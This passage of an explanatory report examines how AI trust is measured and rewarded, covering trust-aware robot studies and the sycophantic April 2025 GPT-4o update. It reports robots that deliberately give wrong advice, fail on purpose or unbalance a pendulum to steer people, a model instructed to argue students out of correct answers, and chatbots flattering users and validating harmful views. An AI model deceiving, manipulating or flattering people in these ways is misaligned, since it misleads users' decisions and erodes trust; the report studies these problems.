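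A trusting attitude does not always lead to careless behaviour. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that measured people's complacency about everyday automation with a questionnaire. In one condition, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 percent of a system's failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7 percent.

### Acceptance, weight of advice and return visits

Behavioural measures such as acceptance rates avoid the wording problems because they record what people did. Acceptance is loosely related to stated trust. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57, which means that differences in stated trust account for about a third of the differences in acceptance.

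It can also be hard to tell from a conversation whether the user accepted what the assistant said. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat records show what users write next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide. For example, a customer who doubts an answer may still thank the assistant and then phone the helpline.

Psychologists who study advice often use a finer measure. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice and makes a second estimate. The *weight of advice* is how far they moved towards the adviser:

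Weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a customer expects an outage to last ten hours, the assistant predicts four, and the customer then settles on seven, the weight of advice is (7 − 10)/(4 − 10), or 0.5. This captures partial influence, which an acceptance rate misses. But the weight is 0.5 whether the outage lasts three hours or twelve, so it doesn't measure whether the influence helped. It is undefined if the first estimate matches the advice. It also requires a first estimate, and ordinary users rarely write one down before asking.

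Return visits cover a longer period and may reflect consequences that the user didn't know about during the conversation. However, they can't be traced to a particular answer, and for a support assistant, more of them may indicate worse help. Customers may return every evening if their connection still drops, but have no reason to come back once it works.

None of these measures separates over-reliance from under-reliance. To tell them apart, a developer needs answers already known to be right or wrong and a record of which ones users accepted.

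### Raising trust without raising accuracy

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with such a set. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. Participants got no feedback. In the table, the last two columns average the results for right and wrong answers, which were equally common:

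| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

This is close to the example of A and B. Theta's accuracy was the same throughout, but a developer who maximised acceptance would choose explanations without sources. Participants were most accurate with sources and no explanation, the version they accepted least often. The gap of about ten points in acceptance is too large to be luck. The five-point gap in participants' accuracy could be partly luck, so it is safer to conclude only that the extra acceptance brought no extra accuracy.

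The levels are not typical, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. As a result, the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

Adding links to sources also raised participants' confidence in their final answer, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of that difference may be because more careful participants opened them.

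Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that come to about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Training for acceptance would therefore favour removing the contradiction even if the answer stayed wrong, and users would lose one of the few signs of the error.

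Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

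People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The data were 25 times as likely if confidence differed between long and short explanations as if it didn't. But longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would rate the right one higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with no explanation, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Ranking the answers by the models' internal probabilities would put the right one higher 75 to 78 percent of the time.

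Wording also had a strong effect. People gave the highest estimates to answers that began "I am sure", lower ones to "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest to "I am not sure". In these experiments the prompt determined the phrase, regardless of the model's internal probability. A reward for trust would therefore teach a model to sound sure and penalise it for admitting doubt, even when the doubt was justified.

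Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing ratings to simulate a model whose wording matched its internal probability. People's estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. Outside the experiment, a doubtful user could look the answer up or ask someone else. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5, but the finding concerns how people read explanations and may well apply to newer models.

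*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Of the conditions it compared, false trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the answer's merits and its faults.

### Whether trust catches up with quality

Most of these studies measure trust after a single session or answer. A customer who follows bad advice for a month may stop trusting the assistant, so a developer could argue that trust measured over repeated use will reflect quality.

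In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of this argument. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. Students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's original answer.

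Students adjusted to how often the model had been right. It persuaded 95 percent of those for whom it had always been right, 80 percent of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61 percent of those for whom it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, the figures were nearly equal at 90, 88 and 89 percent.

Those final questions were ones the students had felt unsure about. A third experiment with 420 students used a question that each had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and assigned feedback at random. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it persuaded in conversation:

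| | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference without feedback could be due to chance. With feedback, trust followed the assistant's record, which supports the developer's argument. But the record also made the next mistake more dangerous, since two thirds of the students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low specificity, meaning that it reflected the assistant's general quality rather than the quality of the answer in front of them.

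Trust also started high. In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave feedback, people sided with the model in 83 percent of first disagreements, before it had any record, and with human advisers in 50 percent. This left little room for a good record to raise trust, so people adjusted mainly by losing trust when they learned of errors.

Students' questionnaire answers didn't match their behaviour. Without feedback, they rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed both equally. With feedback, most adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer, then gave it only 2.5 out of 7 for whether they would follow its advice in a real situation. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely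 associated with successful persuasion.

These experiments are a severe test. Conversations in the first one averaged 1.2 minutes, the model was trying to persuade, and few real products are always wrong. Some earlier studies of human advisers found that people could judge an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when a guess was absurd. Months of use might give people more such clues.

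*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions cover a single session. It also describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its flaws. Their growing trust could reflect good calibration or complacency, depending on how often they caught the system's errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to verify the results.

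### When users can check

Trust can follow quality if users find out soon enough whether an answer was right and can connect the result to the answer. A programmer who runs a suggested fix often learns within seconds. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take much longer to appear, and that a failed job application can have many causes. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a clear answer.

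Prior knowledge can partly replace feedback. In the first two experiments, the opening conversations were about questions that students felt sure about. In those conversations, the model won 84 percent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57 percent when it did not. On the final questions, where students were unsure, arguing for the truth gave it no advantage. People usually consult an assistant about things they don't know, so they often lack the knowledge they need to judge its answers.

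The timing of a rating matters even when the advice is easy to check. The customer whose connection drops at eight in the evening might chat with the assistant at four and rate it a minute later. That rating can only reflect how convincing the advice was. A rating requested the next morning would at least come after the customer had seen whether the connection held.

### Whether developers train on measured trust

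In the public accounts described so far, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor don't report training a chatbot or coding assistant on a measured trust score. Han and colleagues at Meta mention trust only as a signal to explore. Companies don't publish all their rewards, so this isn't evidence that nobody trains on trust scores.

Many experiments count accepting a system's output as trusting it. By that measure, Cursor already rewards its autocomplete model, Tab, for user trust, because it rewards accepted suggestions. Under Cursor's simplified rule, the reward doesn't depend on whether the code works. Acceptance is a better guide to quality for code than for medical advice because programmers can often test the code, but they accept the suggestion before they run it.

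## Robots whose reward includes human trust

Robotics researchers have most explicitly studied trust as something a machine can estimate and influence. When a robot works with one person on a series of tasks, it gets evidence of that person's trust each time they step in or let it continue, and the result of each task is usually clear within seconds. They can therefore model how success and failure change trust, how trust affects what the person does next, and how the robot should respond.

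Papers use the term "trust-aware" for two designs. In one, the robot estimates a person's trust to predict what they will do, but its reward depends only on the task. In the other, the reward also includes trust, so the robot can increase its reward by gaining trust even if the task goes no better.

### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used trust only for prediction. They had a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person watched. Before each move, the person could see which object the arm was reaching for and could pick it up instead. The team earned these rewards:

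| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If a person thinks the robot will succeed with probability b, the expected reward for letting it take the glass is 3b − 9(1 − b), which is positive only if b is above 75 percent. Failing with a bottle carries no penalty, so even a distrustful person has little reason to step in when the robot reaches for one.

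The planning method is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to choose actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot works as follows:

1. It assigns a probability to each level of trust.
2. It reaches for an object, and the person steps in or doesn't.
3. It updates the probabilities. Stepping in is evidence of low trust, while a success tends to raise trust and a failure to lower it.
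4. It chooses the next object to maximise the expected reward over the rest of the task.

Chen and colleagues studied how trust changes and affects behaviour using data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust in it after each object. A model that included trust predicted participants' interventions slightly better than one that didn't, though people varied widely.

The researchers compared this trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust, in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20. The robot that ignored trust took the glass first because the glass had the highest reward. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and took the glass last. People working with the trust-aware robot stepped in to take the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often in the laboratory, and the team earned significantly more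 in both experiments.

Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot did better mainly because it attempted the risky object after people had seen it succeed. Both robots always succeeded when people let them try, so in these experiments more trust could only help.

### When more trust makes the task go worse

Chen and colleagues used simulation to study a robot that fails with the glass 90 percent of the time. Success earns 3 and failure loses 9, so letting the robot try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average. The person should therefore step in, but a trusting person is less likely to do so. The researchers also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

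Under the policy that maximised task reward, the robot began with the can to test how much the person trusted it. If the person let it proceed, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass. Under a policy that maximised trust, the robot reached for the glass first. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was most likely to step in then, before the robot could fail. If the robot did fail, it had less trust to lose than it would later.

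Over 10,000 simulated runs, the task-maximising policy averaged −1.36 and the trust-maximising policy −1.65, a statistically significant but fairly small difference. The finding that maximising trust can hurt performance comes from these simulations, which used a model fitted to people's earlier responses, although later papers attribute it to Chen and colleagues' study of human subjects. Deliberate failure also made up for the arm's inability to speak, and a robot that could warn people about the glass might not need to drop any bottles.

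### Trust as a running count

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a study, done entirely in simulation, of a robot whose reward includes human trust. The robot scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each one. The gear protects the person but slows the team down.

The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, represent the person's good and bad experiences with the robot, and expected trust is α/(α + β). Correct advice adds 10 to α and wrong advice adds 20 to β, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes.

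Suppose α is 100 and β is 50, so expected trust is 0.667. Correct advice raises it to 110/160, or 0.688. Wrong advice lowers it to 100/170, or 0.588, a change nearly four times as large. Each event changes trust less as experience builds up. With α at 400 and β at 200, expected trust is again 0.667, but wrong advice lowers it only to 0.645.

In this model, expected trust settles below the robot's accuracy because each failure counts twice as much as a success. If a robot is right 75 percent of the time, expected trust in it settles near 7.5/(7.5 + 5), or 0.6.

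The simulated person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to expected trust. Guo and colleagues tried two models of what the person does otherwise. In the *disuse* model, the person ignores the robot and uses their own judgment, based on less accurate information. In the *reverse-psychology* model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

### Deliberately opposite advice

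With a reward only for the task, the robot learned to exploit a person who followed the reverse-psychology model. Suppose α is 50 and β is 100, so trust is one third, and the robot is certain that the next site is safe. Under the study's weights for health and time, entering a safe site costs 50 points with gear and 6 without:

Honest advice ("no gear"): 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 50 = 35.3

Opposite advice ("wear gear"): 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 50 = 20.7

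The robot loses fewer points by giving the wrong advice. The person then finds no threat and counts the advice as a failure, so trust falls from 0.333 to 0.294. That makes the person more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises next time, so wrong advice works better. When trust was close to one half, the robot tended to push it down, because failures change trust faster than successes do and a very distrustful person is as predictable as a very trusting one.

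Under the disuse model, the robot gave honest advice throughout. It had nothing to gain from misleading someone who would simply ignore it.

To discourage opposite advice, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust:

R(k) = R_task(k) + λ(k) · 1[trust gained]

The last term is 1 if the advice at site k raises trust and 0 otherwise. Its weight is λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth. The weight shrinks because there are fewer later decisions for the added trust to improve, from 14 after the first site to none after the last. A large bonus throughout would bring back the problem of maximising trust at the expense of the task.

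In the example above, honest advice scores 14.7 points lower than opposite advice. If the calculation includes only the current site, the bonus exceeds that difference at the first two sites but not afterwards. The full simulation also includes later sites, and the robot still misled a distrustful person at the last site.

Guo and colleagues ran each combination of reward and assumption 10,000 times. The table shows average task scores, where less negative is better, for an accurate robot that starts with trust of 0.33. Final trust is in brackets:

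| Robot assumes a distrustful person will | Simulated person actually will | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Do the opposite | Use own judgment | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
| Use own judgment | Do the opposite | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |
| Use own judgment | Use own judgment | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |

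The bonus raised final trust but lowered the score by 65 points when the robot correctly expected reverse psychology. It improved the score by 46 points when the robot wrongly expected reverse psychology, because opposite advice doesn't help someone who ignores it. The bonus made almost no difference to a robot that expected people to use their own judgment, because that robot was already honest.

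The bonus was only a partial correction, since final trust was 0.35, barely above where it started, while the robots that assumed disuse reached 0.48. The assumption about people also mattered more than the bonus. With only the task reward, robots that assumed the wrong kind of person lost 98 or 110 points. If the robot started with trust of 0.67, the bonus reduced its score by at most a few points, because the robot had less to gain from opposite advice.

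### Limiting what trust may cost

The weights in that bonus were chosen by hand, and nothing in the formula limits how much task performance the robot might give up. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, let the designer set a limit, ε. The trust reward for each round is:

R_trust = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is a number assigned to each state of trust, and γ is a discount of 0.9 per round. Adding the discounted rewards over N rounds cancels the intermediate terms and leaves γ^N · Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state). The starting state is the same for every policy, so the total trust reward can differ between policies only through the final state.

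Guo and colleagues set Φ so that this difference can't exceed ε. They use:

Φ = ε · α / (γ^N · N · w)

where w is the amount that one success adds to α. A robot that succeeds in every round earns exactly ε more in total trust reward than one that never succeeds. If the best policy under the combined reward gives up some task reward, it must make up the loss in trust reward, so it can't lose more than ε on the task.

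They tested this on a similar simulated mission with a reverse-psychology person. At the first site, the robot estimated a 6 percent chance of a threat, so the honest advice was to go without gear. With ε at 0, the robot gave the opposite advice whenever trust was below about one half. With ε at 30, it gave honest advice over a wider range of trust, and with ε at 300, it did so in most cases. Task losses stayed within the limit.

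The guarantee covers expected performance when people respond as the robot assumes, but it doesn't limit the loss if they respond differently. Guo and colleagues also assume that the robot has already learned how strongly successes and failures affect each person's trust. They also describe a version that rewards moving trust towards a chosen target instead of always raising it. This could discourage excessive trust, though the designer would need to know the right target.

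### What happened with real people

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) report in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* that a trust-update model accurately tracked participants' trust from moment to moment. However, they also found three groups of participants, which they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The disbelievers expected less of the robot from the start, and the oscillators were more frustrated than the Bayesian decision makers. These results support modelling trust as something that changes with experience, but a robot that assumes everyone follows the same pattern will misjudge some people.

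A user study also suggests that robots can use a model of trust to mislead real people. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a person and a robot balanced a pendulum together. The robot also earned reward for getting the person more involved, and it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum. Participants took on more of the balancing, and their responses suggest that they misunderstood what the robot was trying to do. The robot's reward was for involvement, so the study doesn't test a reward for trust or the opposite-advice strategy.

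*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports that, in a model fitted to people's behaviour, denial was the most effective way for a robot to avoid losing trust after a failure. Long explanations worked best once trust was already low. A robot rewarded only for keeping trust high could therefore learn to deny its failures, although the researchers had not yet tested a policy based on the model.

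In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested a robot that estimated human trust but earned reward only for the task. Participants supervised a simulated robot as it collected objects from shelves. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the person interrupted. The team lost 4 points if the robot failed.

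The robot succeeded with 75 percent of difficult objects, so each attempt that went ahead was worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. From earlier data on 33 people, the researchers estimated that a trusting person would allow 94 percent of these attempts and a distrustful one 43 percent. An attempt was worth about 1.18 points with a trusting person and 0.54 with a distrustful one, compared with 1 for asking for help. The robot asked for help with difficult objects unless it was at least 73 percent sure that the person trusted it. At almost exactly that level, attempting and asking have the same immediate value, so the robot's advantage came mostly from avoiding interruptions and little from building trust for later.

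In a test with 18 participants with usable data, this robot's median score was 84, compared with 69 for one that ignored trust and never asked for help. Average trust on a questionnaire was also higher, at 50.7 against 44.9. But the test didn't include a robot that always asked for help with difficult objects. Such a robot would have scored about 76 on average by Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates, so some of the gain may have come simply from asking more often.

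Trust and performance can also conflict when robots interact with real people. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a controller for a robot car that can drive unpredictably to influence another driver or transparently to keep that driver's trust. In a user study, the controller that balanced influence and trust produced more trust than one designed only for influence, and better task performance than those designed only for trust.

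Another option is to reward accurate beliefs about what the robot can do. In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), people and a robot filled a shopping list together, though neither could pick up every item. The robot earned extra reward when its estimate of the person's beliefs matched its real abilities, and less if the person had too little or too much confidence in it. For an item the robot succeeds with 80 percent of the time, the extra reward is 1 when the person's estimate is also 80 percent, 0.7 when it is 50 percent and 0.8 when it is 100 percent. The robot could hover above the sweets to show that it was unable to pick them up.

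Among the 24 participants analyzed, those who worked with this robot earned more in the last three of five rounds and reported more trust than those who worked with a standard one. The standard robot had neither the extra reward nor a model of what each partner could do, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra reward contributed to these differences.

Higher trust didn't always improve the result. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) had 24 students search 40 simulated sites with a robot that recommended when to use an armoured vehicle. One version learned how each student weighed safety against time and adopted the same priorities. Average trust in this version was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for a version with fixed priorities, and students followed an average of 35.6 recommendations instead of 28.2. They felt they were performing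 better, but their scores did not improve significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so the robot had mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. A reward based on trust or acceptance would still have been much higher for the version that adapted to them.

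## Rewarding agreement: the April 2025 ChatGPT update

A chatbot can also win approval by agreeing with what people already think. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, praising or validating users beyond what the facts support. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the update had made the model too sycophantic.

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, and users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes the exchange. More worryingly, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger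 for someone posing as a person with an eating disorder, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

To reduce the problem quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

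That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept it because returning to an earlier version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### What changed in the reward

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. OpenAI had tested them separately and each had looked beneficial. The company's post-mortem of 2 May is more certain about some parts of the explanation than others:

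| Claim | How firmly OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Stated as fact |
| The changes caused sycophancy in combination | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift by favouring agreeable replies | "Likely" |
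| Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Other accounts are less careful. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* states as fact that memory strengthened the effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. This fits OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights or describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the explanation directly.

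It is also unclear how new the signal was. In its first statement, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, but in the post-mortem it called the reward signal an addition. It may have used the clicks differently before.

Changes that are harmless separately can still cause trouble together. Suppose a customer tells the internet provider's support assistant that their old router is fine, when in fact it is failing. A candid reply disagrees with the customer and an agreeable one doesn't. The main reward gives the candid reply 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.6, while a model that predicts thumbs-up clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by:

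0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w

With w at 0.2, the candid reply still wins by 0.08. Now suppose that new training data makes agreeable replies sound better informed, which cuts the candid reply's lead on the main reward from 0.2 to 0.08. Without the thumbs signal, the candid reply still wins. A developer who tested each change separately would therefore have approved both, but together they change the candid reply's lead to 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.4, or −0.016, so training favours the agreeable reply.

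### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published model behaviour guidelines discouraged it and employees had discussed the risk. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

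The A/B test compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so a good result couldn't show whether the model had become more useful or more flattering.

Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

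Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that return visits counted in the update's favour. OpenAI had used intelligence and safety scores to narrow many candidate versions to a handful, then tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees described a Slack channel the team set up to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the team's concerns and released HH. Its post-mortem mentions usage patterns but not daily returns.

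This evidence is about how OpenAI chose between finished versions of the model. Choosing this way also optimises for the metric, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model on return visits.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits still mattered to OpenAI after the rollback. GPT‑5, which replaced GPT‑4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

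The reporting doesn't explain why test users liked a version that drew such loud complaints. Flattery may be hard to notice in a few replies but obvious once people share examples, or the people who complained may not have been typical users.

### Agreement in preference data

Researchers had found signs of the problem before 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

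Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback rewards this behaviour, using 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and a statistical model used the results to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user was among the most predictive features. But people also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

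They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

The 95 percent figure overstates the preference for agreement. The corrections in that comparison gave no explanation, while each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates under another reward model. The reward model being tested may have favored the sycophantic replies for their detail and polish as well as their agreement.

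Crowdworkers generally preferred corrections with explanations to the sycophantic replies, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so this part of the study tested whether a convincing falsehood could fool people who didn't already believe it, not whether people enjoy being told they are right.

### Flattery, trust and apologies

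Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who did have a stake in the answer. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was well above that. This comparison included only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, about 900 of some 3,000 requests for a typical model.

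The preprint also reported two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third in the version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. One of these also varied the reply's warmth, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the live experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT‑4o instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

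The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the approving AI. Trust used a scale from 0 to 7, and the other measures used 1 to 7:

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
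| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after an approving one.

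The live experiment randomly assigned participants to an approving or a disapproving AI, regardless of what they had done. Neither version judged the conflicts, so greater accuracy can't explain why participants trusted the approving one more. A developer who chose between the two by stated trust, perceived quality or intention to return would have picked the approving one.

The experiments compare approval with condemnation, though, and have no neutral condition because, according to Cheng and colleagues, people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from dislike of a harsh critic, and a tactful adviser who raised the other person's point of view might have earned as much trust as the flatterer. The outcomes are also intentions that participants stated after a single session, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or came back.

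A friendlier tone didn't significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that an assistant could keep a warm tone and still disagree with users, and that making a sycophantic assistant sound colder wouldn't solve the problem.

How much participants said they trusted a reply also poorly predicted how much it influenced them. Those who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed it came from a person, but the reply affected both groups' judgment of the dispute about equally.

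### Sycophancy from other sources

Thumbs ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed. Some forms then increased during reinforcement learning. But using the same reward model to select the best of up to 32 replies made two forms of sycophancy less common, so optimising for human preferences doesn't always increase it. Soon after the rollback, Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought the whole industry had the problem and that fixing it would take substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

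More recent work also questions how much blame human preferences deserve. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, because a model should agree with a user who is right. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was in three preference datasets. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

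| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a site that compares chatbots | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

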